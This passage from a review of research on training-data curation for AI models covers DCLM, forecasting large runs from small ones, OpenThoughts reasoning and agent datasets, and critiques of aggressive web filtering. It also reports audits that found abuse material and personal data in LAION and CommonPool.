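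That model's performance reflected more than the filter, because the team also added code and mathematics, changed the mixture towards the end, and made a model soup of two final versions. Two models they trained on 280 billion tokens each give a cleaner comparison. The one trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 50.8% on MMLU, and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a rival filtered dataset, scored 37.3%. Removing passages that overlapped with MMLU questions did not lower the score, so leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation.

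### Predicting a large run from small ones

Both benchmarks rely on the assumption that small experiments can guide large ones. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) examined a related assumption, that small runs can be used to predict the result of a large run on the same data. Earlier forecasts mostly covered models trained with the most efficient balance of model size and data, and predicted only the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. But developers tend to train smaller models for longer, because these are cheaper to use, and to judge them by their benchmark scores.

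The team trained 104 models on three datasets and fitted two formulas:

L = E + (aM^η + bM^−η) × C^−η

error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

In the first formula, L is the loss, C the compute, M the number of training tokens per parameter, and E the loss that no amount of training can remove. The other letters are constants fitted to the small runs. Raising M shifts the whole curve but does not change η, the rate of improvement with compute, so a few small runs can be used to forecast the loss of a long one. The second formula converts the loss into an average error on benchmarks.

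The first formula predicted the loss of a model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%, using 300 times less compute than the full run. Predicting average benchmark error took more compute, about a twentieth of the target run's, and was accurate to within 3% for the largest model on each of the three datasets. Individual benchmarks were harder to predict. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to complete a passage, the predicted error was off by between 26% and 82%. Gadre and colleagues also used only existing datasets, so the study does not show whether small runs can rank new ones.

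### Whether small runs pick the right dataset

Both benchmarks measured how well results at small scale predicted results at larger scale. In DataComp, the rank correlation between scales was 0.71 to 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. The small-scale rankings were useful but imperfect, as the eventual winner among the seven main filtering strategies came fourth at the smallest scale. DCLM compared ten datasets' scores at 7 billion parameters with their scores at three smaller model sizes. The correlations were 0.838, 0.956 and 0.982, rising with the size of the smaller model. These are Pearson correlations, which measure how close the scores lie to a straight line, so they can stay high even when two close competitors swap places.

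Both teams also varied the training settings and found that the order of datasets largely held. But Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that the order can depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps in which training adjusts a model. They trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM-Baseline and on a version from which they had removed repetitive text more strictly. DCLM-Baseline produced the better model at one ordinary learning rate and the worse one at a slightly higher rate.

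The objection to a fixed recipe is that using identical settings for every dataset may favor whichever dataset happens to suit them. Developers tune the settings of a large model to the data they have chosen, so on this view the best dataset is the one that gives the best results after such tuning.

Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with an approximation for a single training step:

change in test loss ≈ −η × A + ½ × η² × B

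Here η is the learning rate. A measures how far a step that helps on the training data also helps on the test data, and B measures how sharply the loss curves along that step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first dataset has A = 10 and B = 40, and the second has A = 8 and B = 10:

| Learning rate | First dataset | Second dataset | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.098 | −0.0795 | First |
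| 0.2 | −1.2 | −1.4 | Second |

At a tiny learning rate the second term almost vanishes and only A matters. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed training small models at rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The small models will be poor, but they only need to rank the datasets correctly. The team proved that this works for a simplified kind of network, then tested it on 23 datasets with large models tuned separately for each. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 at standard rates and above 0.92 at tiny ones.

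This criticism does not overturn DCLM's results. The "large" models behind it had at most 1 billion parameters, and the small ones were much smaller than DCLM's smallest. DCLM compared example texts using 7-billion-parameter models, so that comparison did not depend on extrapolation, and the differences were large. The criticism matters most when candidates perform similarly, as with the two versions of DCLM-Baseline. It also reveals a weakness in DCLM's evidence, because high correlations between fixed recipes cannot show what would happen after tuning.

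Other studies also had mixed results. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that data chosen with small models was much better than random data for a 760-million-parameter model. However, beating random data is easier than separating two good datasets, and the benefit began to shrink once the small model used a quarter of the compute. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes on 25 datasets and found that small models predicted results on MMLU with much less compute than on HellaSwag. Results on some benchmarks were hard to predict at any size.

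*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) raises a problem for both sides. Small models often score near chance on benchmarks, which makes direct comparison noisy, but their loss on generic text also predicts later benchmark results poorly. Wang's remedy ranks datasets mainly by loss, although it also improved most benchmark rankings.

### From web text to reasoning and agents

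On 5 June 2025 Schmidt announced OpenThoughts, which applied the same approach to fine-tuning. He called it his group's third large open dataset. It is for training reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Developers can create such a model by fine-tuning an ordinary one on questions paired with a stronger "teacher" model's working and answers, but the leading companies had not published their data.

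In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on a six-step data pipeline. For each option at a given step, they built a set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on it and averaged the model's scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. They generally carried the best option forward to the next step.

| Step | Finding |
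|---|---|
| Find questions | The best source of code questions beat the worst by 17.2 points |
| Mix sources | The best two code sources beat the best sixteen by about 5 points |
| Filter questions | Keeping hard questions, or those that drew long answers, beat random choice by 4 points in mathematics and 6 in code |
| Remove duplicates, collect more answers | Sixteen answers per question worked about as well as more questions |
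| Filter answers | No method clearly beat keeping everything |
| Choose the teacher | QwQ-32B beat DeepSeek-R1 by 1.9 points for code and 2.6 for mathematics |

Two of these findings run against common practice. Discarding answers that looked wrong did not help, and QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 scored 23 points higher on one science test. As with filtering networks, a model's own score was a poor guide to the quality of the data it produced. But fastText, the winning method in DCLM, did worse at choosing questions than a language model did.

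The final dataset has 1.2 million examples. The model trained on it, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3% on 12 tests, compared with 42.9% for DeepSeek's distilled model of that size and 53.2% for the next-best model with open data. Those two models started from different base models. When Guha and colleagues used the same base model throughout, they still found their data better than four other public datasets.

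The work then extended to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The OpenThoughts-Agent team released about 15,000 recorded agent runs in December 2025, and a much larger study followed in June 2026. Schmidt is also last author of *Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks. Mike Merrill and Alex Shaw co-lead that project.

*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared 95 sources of tasks by training models on 10,000 recorded runs from each. The models solved between 0% and 32% of a sample of real software-repair problems. Of five possible teachers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest on the team's benchmarks but produced the worst training data. Keeping only runs with at least five turns helped, even after the team accounted for their greater length.

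A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 100,000 examples averaged 44.8% on seven agent benchmarks. The best earlier model with open data averaged 40.9%, though it scored well above the new model on medical tasks. All the fine-tuning started from Qwen3 models, so it is unclear how much the recipe depends on that model family. The OpenThoughts-Agent team has since gathered about 1.7 million recorded runs in *AgentTrove*.

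The agent study also contains a small example of the problem Wang and colleagues raised. At 10,000 examples, rewriting the task descriptions brought no reliable gain, so Raoof and colleagues kept the originals. When they scaled up, one of their best sources had only 997 distinct tasks, and recording more runs of the same tasks stopped helping after about 32,000 examples. Rewriting those 997 tasks into more than 21,000 versions let the model keep improving up to 100,000 examples.

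## How others used the work, and what they disputed

### Use by other developers

The most detailed evidence that other developers used the group's work comes from Olmo 3, a family of language models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes its training data and code, so readers can check what went into the models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens, about three-quarters of it web text.

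They used some of the group's data directly. They took the text of Common Crawl snapshots from DCLM's pool where it was available, and extracted only the remaining snapshots themselves. They also used DCLM-Baseline to work out the best balance of web topics while their own web data was unfinished. Reasoning examples from OpenThoughts2, an earlier OpenThoughts release, made up 1.25% of the 100 billion tokens in a later stage of training.

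They also borrowed methods. Their rules for discarding bad pages closely follow DCLM's. Like DCLM, they used fastText as the quality classifier, and their examples of good text came from DCLM's two sources plus two collections of chatbot conversations. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they averaged the weights of two runs that differed only in their random seed, which beat the separate runs by 2.9 and 1.6 points in mathematics. They call this "model souping", a term Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022, but cite no source for it in that passage.

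Nine of Olmo 3's authors also worked on DCLM, and two others, Farhadi and Hajishirzi, supervised central members of the group at Washington, so Olmo 3 is not an independent endorsement. Still, these collaborators trusted the methods enough to build on them for a training run of about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs.

Projects with fewer ties to the group borrowed less. In *From Zero to Hero*, Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues (2026) built an open Armenian dataset and model. They cite a 2024 paper by Li and colleagues, most likely DCLM, to support removing duplicates, checking for leaked test questions and comparing datasets on small models first, but they also cite other work for these practices. They did not use a quality classifier. Their source was a clean database of news articles, and they worried that such classifiers discard harmless text.

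*KletterMix* (Kraus, Härle and colleagues, 2026) cites DCLM as an example of careful English curation. The citation is not evidence that the project used DCLM, because its 725-billion-token German corpus is a translation of a different English dataset, ClimbMix.

### Other sources of the data-centric view

The idea of competing on data predates DataComp. Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues proposed a set of data-centric benchmarks in *DataPerf* (2022) nine months earlier. OpenAI had used a trained classifier to filter text even before that, for GPT-3 in 2020.

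The closest parallel to DCLM is FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token dataset that the company Hugging Face released about two months before the DCLM paper. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) also compared ways of cleaning Common Crawl by training identical models on each cleaned version. A stricter version of the dataset, FineWeb-Edu, keeps pages that a classifier rates as educational.

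Some later work draws on both projects. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) took their German text from FineWeb's multilingual successor and modelled their strictest filter on FineWeb-Edu. They mainly studied how often to repeat good text, extending work by Fang and colleagues.

Schmidt also teaches the data-centric view in Stanford's *CS525* (2026), a graduate seminar called "Training Data for AI". The course starts with ImageNet and CLIP and moves on to language models, robotics, biology, data security and law. Students build a training set for a problem of their choice. The assigned readings include FineWeb as well as the group's own papers. The syllabus attributes CLIP's robustness, without qualification, to its improved training data, which is a stronger claim than the 2022 experiments support.

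### What the filters leave out

In her thesis, Nguyen argues that aggressive filters overfit to existing benchmarks and systematically exclude valuable material, such as non-English content. The experiment behind this argument is in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024), which Schmidt co-authored.

Only about a third of the captions in DataComp's 128-million-pair pool are in English, but English captions dominate the pairs that a filter scores highest. A filtering model trained mostly on English may give a good Japanese caption a low score only because of its language. To separate language from content, Nguyen and colleagues translated every caption into English, scored all the pairs again with a data filtering network, and trained the same small CLIP model on each selection. Most of the captions selected after translation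 were originally in other languages.

The results were as follows (scores in percent; GeoDE is a set of photographs of everyday objects from around the world):

| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet | Shifted tests | GeoDE, worst region | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered on original captions | 25.6 million | 31.6 | 26.0 | 68.8 | 35.0 |
| Same images, captions translated afterwards | 25.6 million | 30.4 | 25.2 | 66.8 | 33.1 |
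| Filtered from English captions only | 16.0 million | 28.3 | 23.6 | 66.6 | 32.7 |
| Filtered on translated captions | 25.6 million | 32.9 | 27.5 | 70.9 | 35.9 |
| Original and translated selections together | 51.2 million | 33.6 | 28.0 | 72.5 | 36.1 |

Translating the captions without choosing new images made the model worse, probably because the translations were noisy. The gain therefore came from pairs the original filter had rejected. With ten times as much training, the combined set's lead over the original selection grew from 2.0 to 4.2 points on ImageNet.

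This is good evidence that the filter excluded useful data, but weaker evidence that it overfitted to ImageNet. An overfitted filter should choose the best data for ImageNet, but the rejected data improved ImageNet accuracy too. DataComp's own winning filter, which selects data that resembles ImageNet, is a clearer case of overfitting.

Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *Who's In and Who's Out?*, examined which people DataComp's CLIP filter excludes. They labelled images, captions and source websites by several methods, then compared how often the filter rejected each group. It rejected data associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and favoured data associated with Western countries. Some groups already scarce in the raw pool became scarcer after filtering, which the authors call "exclusion amplification". They inferred the demographic labels from the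 data, so the exact rates are less certain than the overall pattern.

### Running short of good text

Strict filtering also leaves less to train on. DCLM-Baseline keeps about 1% of the raw text in its pool, or 3.8 trillion tokens. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, point out that this is too little for a model with a trillion parameters. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, so such a model would need about 20 trillion. Earlier research found that repeating data becomes less useful after about four passes, and four passes over DCLM-Baseline would supply only 15.2 trillion.

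Schmidt and his collaborators have tried several ways around the shortage, including repeating the data more often. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues found that up to ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset could beat one pass over the ten-times-larger dataset it came from, if they adjusted the training recipe. They could also improve a dataset of a given size by controlling how many times each document appeared in it.

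Olmo 3 applies a similar idea. DCLM's method would draw 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion by keeping the best quarter and using each document once. Ettinger and colleagues got better results by including several copies of the best 5% of documents and single copies of others until they reached the target. In one example from their report, the best 5% appear seven times and the worst 40% are left out.

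Another approach is to rewrite documents that the filter rejects. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model improve low-quality documents, then filtered the results and mixed them with good original text. On DCLM's 22 core tests, this raised the average score by 1.0 point for models with 1 billion parameters, 1.3 points at 3 billion and 2.5 points at 7 billion. The mixture also beat training with access to twice as much web data. About 82% of the rewritten text in the mixture came from documents that the filter would have discarded. However, the rewriting model may add knowledge of its own, so the gain does not measure how much value was in the discarded pages.

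In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (November 2025), Fang and colleagues studied how much models fail to learn from the data they already have. They let models look up passages from standard training datasets while answering questions. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, this helped about as much as using five times the pretraining compute. With extra computation to work through the retrieved passages, Llama 3.1 8B gained 10 points. Retrieval adds computation to every question, while pretraining happens once.

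### The case against filtering

Mohri and colleagues, also at Stanford, propose that a developer with enough compute should not filter at all. Their title refers to a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

Most comparisons of datasets fix the amount of training. Mohri and colleagues instead looked for the lowest loss that each dataset could produce at any cost:

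best loss for a dataset = lowest loss over all model sizes and training lengths

The whole DCLM pool was too large for them to train on, so they drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions. A simple filter for English kept 28% of the tokens, one for repetition kept 45%, and one for common English words kept 50%. The rules from RefinedWeb kept 13%, and the full DCLM-Baseline method kept 2.1%. They then trained models of increasing size for longer and longer, repeating the data as needed, and measured the loss on three other text collections.

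With little compute, the unfiltered sample was the worst choice. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, never seemed likely to do better on it than on the loosely filtered versions. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on data from any of the five filters, and larger models reached that point sooner.

Large models also tolerated deliberately bad text. When the researchers added documents with shuffled words, a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than one trained without them, even when the shuffled text was several times the size of the original sample. A shuffled sentence about Paris and France still shows that the two words go together. Strings of random letters contain no such information and did harm the models, but the harm shrank as models grew.

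Mohri and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical explanation. Suppose a linear model must learn several tasks whose inputs are easy to tell apart, some useful and some junk. The model has a limited capacity r, and the values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, in descending order, measure how much each independent component of the combined problem matters. The lowest possible error is:

error = noise + the sum of σ² for every component after the first r

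With invented values of 3, 2 and 1, a model of capacity 1 has an avoidable error of 2² + 1² = 5. The error falls to 1 at capacity 2 and to zero at capacity 3. A large enough model can therefore learn the junk without forgetting the rest, provided the tasks can be told apart. The researchers expect false statements that look like reliable text to do real damage, though in a brief check of four subjects they found far more web documents supporting the correct answers than contradicting them.

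To estimate how this applies to the full 240-trillion-token pool, they repeated the comparison on samples of up to 10 billion tokens. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over the smallest sample to beat the model trained on filtered data, but about ten passes over the largest. They extended the trend in two ways and estimated that, for the full pool, unfiltered data would overtake filtered data near 10³⁰ operations. They put the largest known training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 2,000 times less, and cited a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

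The researchers approximate compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, and one of their two projections assumes 600 tokens per parameter. Under that projection, the estimated 10³⁰ operations would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on 10 quadrillion tokens, or roughly 42 passes over the entire pool. Developers are unlikely to face this choice soon.

The evidence against DCLM's own filter is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. The DCLM-Baseline filter kept only 2.1% of the small sample, about 14 million tokens, so long training runs repeated those tokens hundreds of times. The experiments on larger samples, on which the 10³⁰ estimate is based, compared unfiltered text only with RefinedWeb. The estimate also extrapolates from 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times larger. The authors acknowledge that they tested only standard dense models, with no training after pretraining,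 and that small samples contain fewer duplicates than the full web. They still expect filtering to matter whenever compute is limited.

The German experiments by Aynetdinov and colleagues seem to point the other way. Their strictest selection contained 28 billion tokens of coherent, informative and educational text. A 350-million-parameter model trained on it for 3.6 passes averaged 39.2% on six tests, compared with 34.4% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens of random web text for one pass. The gap grew slightly, from 4.9 points to 5.1, for models with a billion parameters. Training on the filtered text still gave higher scores after about seven passes.

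The quality of the filter also mattered. Training on another team's selection, repeated 4.8 times, gave worse results than training on random text. Starting with varied text and finishing with the best text never did better than training on the best text throughout.

These results are compatible with those of Mohri and colleagues, because the German study held the training budget fixed. Its longest runs, at 200 billion tokens, covered about half of the available German text once, whereas in Mohri's study unfiltered text tended to do better only after many passes over a large sample. The studies also measured different things. The German team scored answers to test questions, while Mohri's main measure was loss on general text, and a classifier can improve test scores without improving that loss. For a developer with a fixed budget and a good filter, the German result is more useful. Arakelyan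 and colleagues likewise found that repeating their Armenian news text kept helping through eight passes, though by less each time.

### Illegal and private material

Filters are also meant to keep illegal and private material out of the data, and loss and accuracy do not measure how well they do this. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that he had found 3,226 entries in LAION-5B that he suspected of leading to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION-5B contains web addresses and captions, not pictures, but anyone who downloaded the images to train a model could have obtained the material.

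LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion pairs. LAION had compared its links with lists from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 of them, including the 1,008 confirmed cases. This method finds only material that those organisations already know about. Removing links also doesn't affect old copies of the dataset or models developers had already trained on it.

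The DataComp team removed explicit images from CommonPool and blurred faces, but missed some of both. In their 2024 audit, Hong and colleagues found sexually explicit images still in the pool. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues searched about 0.1% of the pool for personal data and found credit cards, passports, driving licences, birth certificates, and more than 800 CVs and other job-application documents. They estimated that the blurring had missed about 102 million faces across the whole pool.

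Hong and colleagues argue that the law should stop treating personal information as free to use just because it is available online. LAION's remedy, which relied on child-protection organisations' lists of known abuse images, would be hard to apply to personal information because nobody has a list of every private document on the web.
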